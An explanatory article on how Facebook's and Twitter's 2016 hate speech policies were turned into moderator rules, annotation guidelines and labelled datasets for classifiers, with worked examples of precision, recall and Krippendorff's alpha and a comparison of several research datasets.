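# How platform definitions of hate speech become labels for machine classifiers, and where meaning is lost

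## What did Facebook and Twitter ban as hate speech in 2016, and what lies between a ban and a classifier?

Hate speech is a loose name for speech that attacks people because of a trait such as their race, religion or sexual orientation. There is no generally accepted definition, and the law differs from country to country. According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), German law forbids incitement to hatred, and posting it can bring a police raid, while the US Constitution protects even very vile speech. Social media companies operate in both countries and write their own rules. A platform's written policy is the public text that sets out what it forbids, and its protected categories are the traits listed in that policy.

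Companies write these policies for people to read, but people alone cannot check everything that users post. Over two months in the spring of 2017, by Allan's figures, Facebook deleted about 66,000 posts a week that users had reported as hate speech. Companies and researchers also build classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "hate speech" to new posts. A classifier usually learns from example posts that people have already labelled, not from the written policy. Those people may have read the policy, a paraphrase of it, or a much longer set of instructions. The posts the classifier flags depend on the examples, the people who labelled them and whatever those people read.

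### Twitter's rule

Twitter announced its rule on hateful conduct on 29 December 2015. According to The Next Web's *Twitter's new rules finally explicitly ban hateful speech* (2015), published that day, users could not "promote violence against or directly attack or threaten other people" because of any of ten traits: age, disability, disease, race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, gender, gender identity or sexual orientation. The rule also banned accounts whose "primary purpose is inciting harm towards others" on the same grounds. The wording was unchanged in June 2016, when Ross, Rist and colleagues adopted it as their definition of hate speech for *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017). In its 2016 user agreement, Twitter made the Twitter Rules part of its contract with every user and reserved the right to remove posts and suspend accounts, without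 taking on any duty to do so.

Twitter had adopted much of this before December. According to Benton's *How Twitter quietly banned hate speech in 2015*, which summarises a history by the legal analyst Sarah Jeong, Twitter banned incitement to violence against people on nine of the ten grounds in April. It put the ban in a separate document, the *Abusive behavior policy* (2015), and left the main Rules page unchanged. The policy covered threats and the promotion of violence "against a person or group". It did not list disease as a ground, and it did not ban attacks that neither threatened nor promoted violence.

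Reporters disagreed about how much the December text changed. The Next Web wrote that the old Rules had contained nothing specific against hatred, which was true of the Rules page but not of the documents behind it. The Associated Press reporter Bailey (2015), in *Twitter revises policy banning threats and abuse*, judged that the new policy did not substantively change what Twitter allowed. That is fair for threats, but the written policy added "directly attack", which can cover an insult that involves no violence. *Scope Creep* (2023), a history of platform policies by The Future of Free Speech, dates Twitter's first explicit ban to 2017, but the 2015 news reports and the copy that Ross and colleagues made in 2016 show that the ban came earlier.

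### Facebook's standard

In 2016 Facebook was using a definition of hate speech from March 2015, when it rewrote its Community Standards, the rules for all users. *Social Media Hate Speech* (openculture.agency, 2020) reproduces the text, under which hate speech "includes content that directly attacks people" because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, sexual orientation, sex, gender, gender identity, or "serious" disabilities or diseases. The word "includes" left room for other content to count as hate speech. Facebook also barred organisations dedicated to promoting hatred.

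A year earlier, the list in the March 2014 version of Facebook's *Community Standards* did not include gender identity, and it ended with "disability or medical condition", without requiring that either be serious. Yet Bickert and Sonderby (2015), in *Explaining Our Community Standards and Approach to Government Requests*, the company's announcement of the rewrite, told users that the policies were not changing and that any new guidance matched past practice. If so, Facebook's reviewers had for some time been applying rules that differed from the public text.

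The 2015 rewrite also spelled out exceptions. Facebook allowed humour, satire and social commentary on the protected topics. Users could repeat someone else's hate speech to condemn it or teach others about it, if they made that purpose clear. They could also challenge ideas, institutions and practices. Cseh's *Facebook Hate Speech Deck*, a later company presentation, illustrates the condemnation exception. Facebook removes a post whose caption calls all Romanian Gypsies criminals, but leaves the same post up when a user from Romania reshares it and asks how anyone could say this.

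### The two texts side by side

Nine categories appear in both policies: race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, disability and disease. The policies are less alike in other respects.

| | Twitter's rule | Facebook's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Further protected category | Age | Sex, as distinct from gender |
| Disability and disease | Any | Only "serious" ones |
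| Forbidden acts | Promoting violence, directly attacking, threatening | Directly attacking |
| Who can be a target | Other people | People, but not ideas, institutions or practices |
| Ban on whole accounts or groups | Accounts that exist mainly to incite harm | Organisations dedicated to promoting hatred |
| Exceptions | None in the rule itself | Humour, satire, social commentary; repeating hate speech to condemn it or educate others |

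A post that calls old people parasites could break Twitter's rule but could not break Facebook's, because Facebook did not list age. Mockery of a mild disability falls on the same line. Sex matters less in practice, since Twitter's "gender" would cover most of the same posts. (Both lists have since grown, for instance by caste, as the later wordings in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) show.)

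The categories are traits such as race and age, which everyone has. Taken literally, both policies protect white people as much as Black people and atheists as much as Muslims. Anyone who wants a program to apply such a list has to decide which groups it stands for. *HateXScore* (2026), a study of how well models explain their hate speech decisions, divides Twitter's categories into named groups, using names that don't appear in the 2016 rule. It lists thirteen groups for race and ethnicity, including "white" and "caucasian", and five for age, from children to seniors.

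Facebook did not publish a definition of "attack" until August 2018, according to The Future of Free Speech, and Twitter's 2016 rule did not define it either. "Directly" is also unclear, since it could mean that the post targets a particular person or that its hostility is explicit. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money". The sentence generalises and may be unfair, but readers could disagree about whether it attacks anyone. They could also disagree about whether refugees fall under a listed category such as national origin, because neither company listed refugees or immigration status in 2016.

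Both companies made clear that they allowed much unpleasant speech. Twitter's November 2015 policy included the words "Offensive content is tolerated", subject to its other rules, and in November 2016 Facebook warned users that content they found disagreeable or disturbing might not break its rules. Rude or profane language that does not attack people on the basis of a protected category is usually called offensive language. A classifier's main task is to distinguish it from hate speech.

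### Why the companies wrote them then

Facebook rewrote its standards after complaints that its policies were unclear and inconsistently enforced, according to Worland's *Facebook updated its community standards* (2015). Prominent Twitter users complained of harassment, and politicians complained that extremists used the service to recruit. In April 2015, Twitter conceded in *Policy and product updates aimed at combating abuse* that its earlier ban on "direct, specific threats" was "unduly narrow". The Twitter Rules grew from 568 words in 2009 to 1,334 in January 2016, according to Jeong's *The History of Twitter's Rules* (Motherboard, 2016).

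In May 2016 both companies signed the European Union's code of conduct on illegal hate speech online. Ross and colleagues say the companies promised to remove illegal messages within 24 hours of a report. The deadline applied to speech that European law forbids, and neither company had written its list of categories to match that law. The code came after both companies' policies, so it cannot explain their wording. Ross and colleagues go directly from the promise to the question of how a program might detect hate speech.

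### From written policy to classifier

Facebook's reviewers needed more than one sentence and a list to apply the written policy. They worked from moderator rules, the detailed internal instructions for applying it, some of which ProPublica later obtained. In mid-2017 the team that handled reports had 4,500 people, and Facebook planned to add 3,000 more. Allan admitted that reviewers could not see the social relationships around a post and judged only its text or images. Reviewers' decisions can feed directly into software. In April 2015 Twitter was testing a feature that limited the reach of suspected abuse, based partly on how closely a tweet resembled content that the safety team had already found abusive.

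Researchers outside the companies write their own annotation guidelines, the instructions for people who label posts for a dataset. They often start from the platforms' public policies, and the wording changes as they copy it. *Hate Lingo* (2018), a study of the language of online hate, names both companies' 2016 policies as its inspiration and defines hate speech as "direct and serious attacks on any protected category of people". In Facebook's standard, "serious" had described disabilities and diseases. In *Hate Lingo* it describes the attacks, and its list of protected categories no longer includes age or gender identity. The guidelines for *Latent Hatred* (2021), a dataset of implicit hate speech, define it as content that "promotes, attacks, or threatens other people". Twitter had banned promoting violence against people, but this definition omits "violence", so "promotes" no longer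 makes sense. Other researchers depart from the platforms' definitions on purpose. *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016) counts any offence motivated by bias against an aspect of a group, including behaviour and physical appearance. It concedes that any definition simple enough for a computer program is open to dispute.

Annotators then read the guidelines and label the posts, usually with less information than a moderator has. Twitter's staff could look through the account behind a reported tweet, including its profile and other tweets. Ross and colleagues used only the text of each tweet and discarded replies and retweets, because a reader might need the other tweet to understand them. Their annotators therefore could not apply the part of Twitter's rule about an account's primary purpose.

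Each annotator's answer is reduced to a label, either "hate speech" or "not hate speech", or sometimes a choice of "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". When several annotators judge the same post, dataset makers commonly keep only the majority label, so a post that all three annotators called hateful looks the same as one that only two of them did. The label also leaves out the annotators' reasons, so a post judged hateful because of a threat gets the same label as one judged hateful because of a slur.

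Training a classifier means adjusting it until its outputs match the labels on the training posts as closely as possible. The classifier learns to use whatever in the text tends to occur with a label, whether or not it appears in the policy. Developers then test the classifier on labelled posts that were not used in training. Ross and colleagues, following earlier work, treat agreement among annotators as an upper bound on expected performance, since a classifier is unlikely to match people's answers better than people match each other's.

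### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hateful according to their labels.

| | Label: hateful | Label: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The 30 harmless posts it flags are false positives. They are only about 3% of all harmless posts, but half of the posts the classifier would take down. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises recall and lowers precision.

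Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when hate is rare. This classifier labels 950 of 1,000 posts correctly, or 95%, but a program that never flags anything would get the same score.

"Truly hateful" in these measures means hateful under the definition in use. If 5 of the 30 correct flags were posts attacking old people, they would be correct under Twitter's 2016 rule but false positives under Facebook's list. Switching to Facebook's list would lower precision from 50% to about 42%, with no change to the program.

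### Measuring agreement among annotators

All those counts take the labels as given. To find out how far annotators agree on them, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they disagree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they disagree more often than that. It works for any number of annotators and for ratings on a scale as well as yes-or-no answers.

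Take two annotators who judge the same 100 posts. Both call 2 of them hate, both call 92 not hate, and they differ on 6. Observed disagreement is 6 in 100, or 0.06. For the expected figure, put all 200 answers in one pool. Ten of them are "hate": four from the 2 posts on which the annotators agreed, and six from the 6 on which they differed. The other 190 are "not hate". The chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool will differ is

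2 × 10 × 190 ÷ (200 × 199) ≈ 0.0955

so alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.0955, or about 0.37. The annotators agree on 94% of posts and still get a low score, because two people who almost always answer "not hate" will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. Of the eight posts that at least one of them called hate, they agreed on two.

The same rate of agreement would give a much higher alpha if hate were common. Suppose two annotators both call 47 posts hateful and 47 harmless, and disagree on 6. Their combined answers then include 100 of each kind, expected disagreement rises to about 0.50, and alpha is about 0.88. Ross and colleagues report that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends a minimum of 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. These annotators meet the higher minimum, while the pair who agreed on only two hateful posts do not reach the lower one.

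## How did Facebook turn its definition into rules for moderators?

In 2008 Facebook's reviewers worked from a single page. It listed things to delete, such as nudity and images of Hitler, and ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year and looked at about 15,000 photos a day, thought the page was too loose. He went on to lead the content policy team and oversaw a 15,000-word rulebook before leaving in 2013. ProPublica reported in June 2017 that many of the company's standards were still based on that rulebook.

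Facebook did not publish its moderator rules until April 2018, and before then outsiders knew them mainly from leaks. In December 2016 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung printed excerpts. The introduction to them, which Durusau quotes on a blog, warned that the rules were constantly changing. A Facebook spokesperson would not confirm that the documents were genuine, according to The Verge's *Facebook’s confusing hate speech policy detailed in leaked documents* (2016). Six months later ProPublica published redrawn copies of Facebook's training slides, and this time the company said only that the exact wording might have changed slightly since.

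The two leaks are consistent except on age. Digital Trends, summarising the German excerpts, reported that young people and senior citizens received extra protection. ProPublica's slides listed age as a trait that Facebook did not protect, and their worked examples depend on age being unprotected.

### The formula

The slides reduced the written policy to a formula, "Protected category + attack = hate speech". The protected categories were essentially those of the public standard, but the slides added a list of traits that were not protected. Techdirt's *Facebook 'Hate Speech' Rules Protect Races And Sexes* reproduces that list: social class, occupation, continental origin, political ideology, appearance, religions, age and countries.

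Some unprotected categories were very close to protected ones. Facebook protected religious affiliation but not religions, so reviewers were to delete an insult aimed at Christians and leave the same insult aimed at Christianity, as Gizmodo's *Leaked Facebook Rules Reveal Why It Won’t Protect Black Children* explains. It also protected national origin but not continental origin. Taken literally, this rule covered attacks on Kenyans but not on Africans, unless the reviewer read "Africans" as a race.

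The rules also divided "attack" into types, including calls for violence, exclusion or segregation, degrading generalisations, dismissive remarks, curses and slurs. A reviewer only had to find a post's target on one list and the type of attack on another, and no longer had to judge whether the post was hateful.

### Combined traits

Many posts attack groups defined by more than one trait. Facebook protected such a group only if every trait in its description was on the protected list, a rule Gizmodo sums up as "protected + not protected = not protected". In training slides published by ProPublica, Facebook asked reviewers which of three groups it protected: female drivers, Black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Silicon Republic reports another pair from the slides, Irish women and Irish teens.

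| Group | First trait | Second trait | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race: protected | Sex: protected | Yes |
| Irish women | National origin: protected | Sex: protected | Yes |
| Irish teens | National origin: protected | Age: not protected | No |
| Female drivers | Sex: protected | Driving: not protected | No |
| Black children | Race: protected | Age: not protected | No |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religious affiliation: protected | Being radicalized: not protected | No |

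Under this rule, adding a word to the description of a group could remove protection but never create it. Facebook would delete a slur against Black people but leave up the same slur against only Black children, even though the first group includes the second. A commenter on Techdirt pointed out that a writer could get around the rule by attacking any group and saying that infants were excepted.

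The opposite rule, protecting any group with at least one protected trait, would also have had absurd results, such as requiring Facebook to delete attacks on white murderers or male terrorists. The company later dealt with such cases one by one. By February 2024, the public policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, protected age and gave occupation "some protections" when a post mentioned either together with a protected trait. It excepted groups described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes, and groups that make up less than half of a larger one. Black children are therefore protected under the newer wording. Radicalized Muslims probably still are not, since a reviewer could place them under either exception.

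### Higgins and Delgado

In June 2017, after a terrorist attack in London, the Louisiana congressman Clay Higgins wrote on Facebook about "radicalized" Muslims, "Hunt them, identify them, and kill them," and "Kill them all." Facebook's reviewers left the post up. A month earlier, the Boston poet and Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado had written, "All white people are racist." Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days.

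Both results follow from the formula. White people are a group defined by race alone, and Delgado made a degrading generalisation about all of them. Higgins named only a subset of Muslims, which the formula did not protect. If a target was unprotected, the severity of the attack did not matter under the hate speech rules, so Facebook could leave up a call to kill while removing an accusation of racism. Facebook separately banned credible threats, but it allowed threats that were unlikely to be carried out.

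Commentators found even this hard to follow. Techdirt attributed the difference to Facebook protecting races but not religions, which is wrong, because Facebook did protect people based on religious affiliation, and that includes Muslims. Gizmodo read the slides as forbidding calls for violence even against subsets. If Gizmodo is right, the reviewers should have deleted Higgins's post.

How a reader described the target also mattered. In 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a call to stop Muslims from entering the United States. ProPublica reported that the post appeared to break Facebook's ban on calls for excluding a protected group, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, allowed it as political discourse. A person close to the decision said the rule on subsets might also have helped, since the post could be described as targeting Muslim immigrants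 rather than Muslims in general.

### Migrants: "filthy" but not "filth"

Facebook did not treat immigration status as a protected category. As large numbers of refugees reached Germany, users complained to Facebook about posts that threatened the refugees, and the company created what its documents called a "quasi-protected" category for migrants. Reviewers were to remove calls for violence against migrants and dehumanising generalisations about them, but leave up calls for exclusion and generalisations that were merely degrading.

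The rules distinguished dehumanising language from degrading language by grammar. Users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because the rules banned comparisons with filth or disease only "when the comparison is in the noun form". The German leak contained the same distinction between "dirty" and "dirt". It also showed that migrants lacked full protection, since reviewers were to delete a curse on Muslims but leave up the same curse on migrants. Many of the migrants then arriving in Germany were Muslims, so a hostile writer could often curse the same people within the rules by calling them migrants.

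Facebook said in 2017 that it did not want to stifle debate about who may cross a country's borders. That is a good reason to allow calls for exclusion, since full protection would have banned an ordinary political position. It does not explain allowing "filthy", because people can argue for a border policy without using that word.

By February 2024 the public policy forbade comparing migrants to dirt or grime, or saying they had bad hygiene. Meta dropped that ban on 7 January 2025, according to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. Meta then trained reviewers to allow a post calling immigrants "grubby, filthy pieces of shit", according to training materials in The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025). Reviewers were to remove "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" but allow "Mexican immigrants are trash!". National origin remains a protected category,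 so the word "immigrants" seems to have lowered the protection of the whole phrase "Mexican immigrants", much as "children" did in 2017.

### Why the rules took this form

Willner gave volume as the main reason. He told ProPublica that, with many millions of decisions a day, the approach had to be "more utilitarian" than a justice system and was not built around individual rights. "All the rules are mildly upsetting," he said. According to the German reports, more than 600 people moderated Facebook posts in Berlin, and each reviewer at the lowest level had to get through 2,000 posts a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 seconds per post, which is enough time to check whether age is on a list but hardly enough to work out how vulnerable a group is in the country where the post appeared. One reviewer said, "We're expected to think like machines." When the reviewer told a team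 leader that a violent picture should come down, the team leader said this was only an opinion.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, stressed consistency across countries. She said that people around the world disagree about what is acceptable to share, and that a single policy will not always produce perfect outcomes. Separate rules for each country would have been awkward, because friends in different countries see the same posts and would have missed parts of each other's conversations.

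Facebook's rule on subsets came from its default of allowing speech. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that some subsets, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, so Facebook left all subsets unprotected. The rule was written with such cases in mind, but it also left Black children unprotected.

Facebook still preferred rules that reviewers could not misread when it stopped keeping them secret and published nearly the whole rulebook, almost 8,000 words, in April 2018. At the time, *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* (Lapowsky and Levy, 2018) described a meeting of the staff who revise the rules. On one disputed question, they agreed that the option that seemed best in principle would be too easily misunderstood in practice, and Bickert kept the existing rule.

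### Should a rule protect every race equally?

Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, objected that the list protected dominant and disadvantaged groups alike. She told ProPublica that this colour-blind approach was "not in the spirit of why we have equal protection" and would protect the people who least need it while taking protection away from those who really do. Techdirt replied that the alternative was worse, because without blanket rules thousands of reviewers would each apply their own biases. It added that white men are not the dominant group everywhere people use Facebook.

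Citron objected to the content of a fixed rule, but Techdirt's reply defends using fixed rules instead of personal discretion. A rule can be precise and still treat groups differently, as the rule on migrants did.

Facebook considered such a rule for gender. According to notes from a January 2019 policy meeting (Facebook, 2019), staff reported that people found "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", although both broke the rules. One option was to give gender the same partial protection as immigration status, covering only the most severe attacks, which Facebook by then called Tier 1. But in the staff's data, men received more Tier 1 attacks, such as "men are trash", while women received more of the lesser kinds, such as statements of inferiority. Under this option, Facebook would therefore have removed more attacks on men than on women, and it would have left up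 many attacks on transgender people. Several women's groups also preferred equal treatment because they feared a backlash against special protection for women. The working group recommended no change. The objections to this option are serious, but they don't show that every unequal rule would fail.

### The 2020 reweighting

By then, software was making many of the decisions. In mid-2019 Facebook began to let its algorithms delete hate speech without sending it to a reviewer first. According to an internal document from April 2020 obtained by The Washington Post, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at white people and men, though the period this figure covers is unclear. Facebook's researchers partly blamed the "race-blind" rules. They also found that the algorithms concentrated on mild, frequent remarks such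 as "men are pigs". Facebook had also barred the software from automatically deleting many slurs, because it could not easily distinguish hostile uses from non-hostile uses among members of the group concerned.

The researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate how harmful 75 examples of hate speech were. Nearly all of the ten rated most harmful attacked minorities, and five attacked Black people. The team proposed that the software should automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Direct threats against anyone would still be removed, and users could still report other hate speech.

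Facebook's leaders rejected the core of this plan in February 2020. The plan would have ended the automatic deletion of attacks on groups such as Mexicans and women. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, later said that under the full plan Facebook would have removed fewer expressions of contempt for multiracial people. His claim is puzzling because people of mixed race were one of the five groups.

In December 2020, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that the company had given types of attack numerical scores for their perceived harm. "Gay people are disgusting" now ranked above "Men are pigs" for automatic removal. Engineers marked contemptuous comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans" as low-sensitivity, and the software stopped deleting them automatically. This cut deletions by about 10,000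 a day, slightly more than the number of posts reported as hate speech that Facebook deleted each day in the spring of 2017.

The definition did not change. Facebook still counted contempt for white people as hate speech, and reviewers could still remove it after a report. But two posts that broke the same rule could now be treated differently, depending on whom they attacked. Based on the Post's two reports, the clearest effect was that more mild attacks on white people and men stayed online. Statt (2020) wrote in *Facebook is stepping up moderation against anti-Black hate speech* that the systems should also look harder for racist posts about minorities. Facebook did not say how many more of these posts it caught. It did say that, of the hate speech it removed, its technology found 95% before any user reported it. This figure does not measure recall, because it leaves out hateful posts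 that nobody found.

### Consistency gained, meaning lost

A fixed formula lets a supervisor check a reviewer's decision. Bickert said Facebook audited every reviewer's work weekly to check that reviewers followed the rules. Users also care about consistent enforcement. At the 2019 meeting, staff reported that many critics of the "men are trash" removals objected less to where Facebook drew the line than to how unevenly it enforced the rule.

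Enforcement was still uneven. Leslie Mac, who runs a racial justice service in Michigan, lost access to her account after writing that white people's silence about racism "is violence". ProPublica could find no rule against the statement, and Facebook apologised after the news site TechCrunch wrote about the case.

The exceptions were the hardest to apply because they depend on what the writer means. Facebook allowed a user to post a photo of herself with the hashtag "dyke", but would remove the same word if it was used to attack someone else. Dwoskin and colleagues found that Facebook, to protect users' privacy, did not show reviewers of hate speech a post's comments, its accompanying photos or the writer's profile picture. In 2016 a reviewer removed a post in which the activist Shaun King had shared hate mail he had received, missing that King was condemning it.

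Reviewers also need examples, and the examples can change a rule. When Facebook banned blackface in August 2020, Bickert said it had always gone against the "spirit" of the policy, but reviewers had trouble recognising it without explicit examples, The Verge reported. Meta's 2025 training materials listed "Japanese are all Yakuza" as allowed and "Black people are all drug dealers" as forbidden, although both accuse a whole protected group of crime. They also marked a slur against a 17-year-old transgender girl as allowed. After The Intercept published that example, Meta said it was a mistake and the post should come down. A reviewer who followed the training would have left the post up, and an audit against the same materials would have marked that decision correct.

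Such decisions become misleading labels if a company trains a classifier on them. A reviewer who followed the 2017 rules and left up an attack on Black children recorded the same outcome as for a holiday photo. The classifier would receive both as examples of posts that are not hate speech.

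## How did researchers turn platform definitions into labelled tweets?

Researchers outside the companies rarely have reviewers' decisions to train classifiers on, so they make their own labels. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) did this for tweets in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, starting partly from the platforms' written policies. Other researchers still use their dataset and definition.

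### From two policies to one sentence

Davidson and colleagues wanted a classifier that could separate hate speech from merely offensive language, which they thought earlier work had confused. They began with a scholarly consensus that hate speech targets disadvantaged groups in a potentially harmful way, then mentioned the laws of the United Kingdom, Canada and France and the policies of Facebook and Twitter. They drew on these definitions to count language as hate speech if it expresses hatred of "a targeted group" or if its writer means to demean, humiliate or insult the group's members. In extreme cases, such language may also threaten or incite violence.

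Amnesty International's *Toxic Twitter* (2018) still quotes Twitter's rule with the same ten grounds. Here is a clause-by-clause comparison of the rule with the new definition.

| | Twitter's rule | The researchers' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Promoting violence, directly attacking, threatening | Expressing hatred, derogating, humiliating, insulting |
| Role of violence | Part of two of the three acts | Extreme cases only |
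| Target | "Other people" | "A targeted group" or its members |
| Grounds | Ten protected categories | None listed |
| Intent | Not mentioned for single posts | Required for derogation, humiliation and insult |
| Whole accounts | Ban on accounts that exist mainly to incite harm | No counterpart |

Omitting Twitter's list of protected traits makes the biggest difference. An insult to landlords or a football club's fans is hate speech under the new definition, because the writer means to insult a group, but it is not hateful conduct under Twitter's rule, because neither group corresponds to a listed trait. The word "targeted" does not narrow the definition, because anyone who insults a group has targeted it. The researchers may have meant the disadvantaged groups in their opening paragraph, but the definition does not mention disadvantage, so annotators had to decide for themselves which groups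 counted.

The definition also covers a broader range of acts. It names insults outright, whereas readers of Twitter's rule could disagree about whether an insult is a direct attack. Davidson and colleagues explain that a definition limited to threats and incitement would leave out much hate speech. That is a good reason to cover more than violence, but Twitter's rule already did, and they give no reason for dropping the list.

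The definition is narrower than the rule in how it treats intent, and an annotator who reads a single tweet can only guess what its writer intended. The researchers wanted to keep certain uses out of the hate speech category: some African Americans' everyday use of a variant of a racial slur, quotations from rap lyrics, and teenagers' use of homophobic slurs while playing video games. The video game example is debatable, because a Twitter moderator could well have treated a homophobic slur against another player as a direct attack based on sexual orientation.

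### From 85 million tweets to 24,802 labels

To find hateful tweets, the researchers started with a word list from Hatebase.org, a site that collects terms internet users regard as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms, found tweets by 33,458 users and downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term on the list. The sample therefore excluded hateful tweets that used none of the listed terms, and it could include harmless tweets because the list has words like "bird" and "charlie".

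Workers on CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small online tasks, then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. They received the definition and a paragraph of further explanation, which the paper does not reproduce. The researchers told them to consider the context in which words appeared, and warned that no word, however offensive, necessarily made a tweet hate speech. At least three workers judged each tweet. The researchers kept the majority label and left out tweets without one, leaving 24,802 labelled tweets.

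| Label | Share by majority | Share by unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

Workers were unanimous on about 70% of the tweets labelled offensive or neither, but on only about a quarter of those labelled hate speech. CrowdFlower reported an agreement score of 92%, which mostly reflects the offensive tweets because there were so many of them.

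Davidson and colleagues attributed the low share of hate speech to the imprecision of the Hatebase list. They also thought their criteria were stricter than those of an earlier Twitter study by Burnap and Williams, which had flagged 11.6% of tweets. But the wording of their definition is not very strict. The "offensive" option may have mattered more, since workers could choose it instead of "hate speech" for an ugly tweet.

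### Sexist insults became merely offensive

Workers tended to label racist and homophobic words as hate speech, but words that demean women as only offensive. Twitter and Facebook both listed gender as a protected category, so a sexist attack could break both platforms' policies and still enter the dataset as "offensive".

The researchers see this as a social bias and warn that such biases enter the algorithms. The definition may have contributed, because it did not tell workers to consider women as a group. For some tweets, though, the "offensive" label was correct. Several of the sexist tweets quoted in the paper repeat rap lyrics or use a coarse word for a woman in passing. One quotes a Kendrick Lamar line that is hard to read as a direct attack on women. The paper does not report how many of the offensive tweets attacked women because they were women, so the size of the loss is unknown.

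### A classifier trained on the labels

Davidson and colleagues turned each tweet into numbers representing its words and short phrases, grammatical patterns, readability, how positive or negative it sounded, and its hashtags and links. They then used logistic regression, which weights each number and adds up the results to estimate the probability of each label. The classifier gave each tweet the most probable label.

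The classifier's overall precision was 0.91 and its recall was 0.90, but on hate speech they were only 0.44 and 0.61. About 1,240 of the 24,802 tweets (5%) were labelled hate speech. At that precision and recall, the classifier found about 760 of them, missed about 480, and wrongly flagged about 960 other tweets. The researchers stress that it mistook only 5% of offensive tweets for hate speech, but offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by about 15 to 1, so there were more of these mistakes than correct flags. The results on new tweets might be worse, because the researchers trained their final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets.

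Some of the classifier's apparent errors were caused by mistakes in the labels. Workers had labelled a tweet as hate speech although it argued for a boycott of the "redskins" name. The classifier classified it as offensive, which was closer to correct. Workers had also failed to label a tweet that called people "subhuman trash" as hate speech, and the classifier correctly did so. Both classifications were scored as errors because they differed from the workers' labels.

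### Waseem and Hovy's checklist

A year earlier, in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) wrote their criteria for hate speech independently of the platforms. They drew on critical race theory, a body of scholarship about how institutions and everyday habits sustain racism. They derived some criteria by reversing the everyday advantages of being white that Peggy McIntosh describes in an essay, such as having an audience and feeling safe. Silencing a minority, for example, became a sign of hate speech. They based the rest on what they call common sense.

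Their checklist has eleven points. A tweet qualifies if it does any of the following:

- uses a sexist or racial slur
- attacks a minority, seeks to silence it or negatively stereotypes it
- criticises a minority without a well-founded argument, or by means of a straw man
- misrepresents the truth or distorts views on a minority with unfounded claims
- promotes hate speech or violent crime without directly using it
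- supports a hashtag such as #BanIslam
- defends xenophobia or sexism

The last point covers ambiguous tweets on these topics from accounts with offensive names.

Most of these points protect only minorities. Didi Delgado's post "All white people are racist", which Facebook removed, would not count as hate speech under the checklist. It could under Davidson and colleagues' definition, because it derogates a group. The checklist is stricter about religion than Facebook's rules, which let users attack Islam as long as they did not attack Muslims. It also requires annotators to judge whether a criticism is well founded, which can take knowledge that the tweet does not contain.

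Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "immigrant", "feminazi" and "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. They labelled 16,914 of the 136,052 tweets they found themselves, marking 3,383 as sexist and 1,972 as racist. About 32% of the labelled tweets counted as hate speech, compared with 5% in the other dataset. Nine users had written all of the racist tweets, so a classifier could appear to recognise racism by learning those users' habits.

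A student of gender studies from outside the team reviewed the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84 (like alpha, kappa corrects for chance). But 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism, and 98% of her changes replaced a label with "neither". For example, the authors saw sexism in a complaint about a contestant's "horrible" lemon tarts, and she did not. Sexist tweets make up 63% of the hate speech in this dataset, whereas the CrowdFlower workers mostly did not label sexist insults as hate speech.

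The two teams also disagreed about slurs. One slur is enough under the checklist, but CrowdFlower workers had to consider more than individual words. The checklist team was not entirely consistent, since it also wrote that tweets can use offensive words inoffensively. Members of both teams later worked together on a paper. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) concedes that the field had "contradictory annotation guidelines", under which some messages were hate speech in one dataset and merely offensive in the other. It proposes sorting abuse by whether it targets an individual or a group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. This would make datasets easier to compare, but it would not settle which groups a definition protects.

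### Facebook's own dataset

Facebook's researchers stayed closer to a written policy. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of 10,000 memes, images with a line of text on them. They defined hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a trait such as race, ethnicity, religion, caste, nationality, disability, disease, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or immigration status. An attack means violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts. Attacks on terrorist groups do not count, nor do attacks on famous people for reasons unrelated to these traits.

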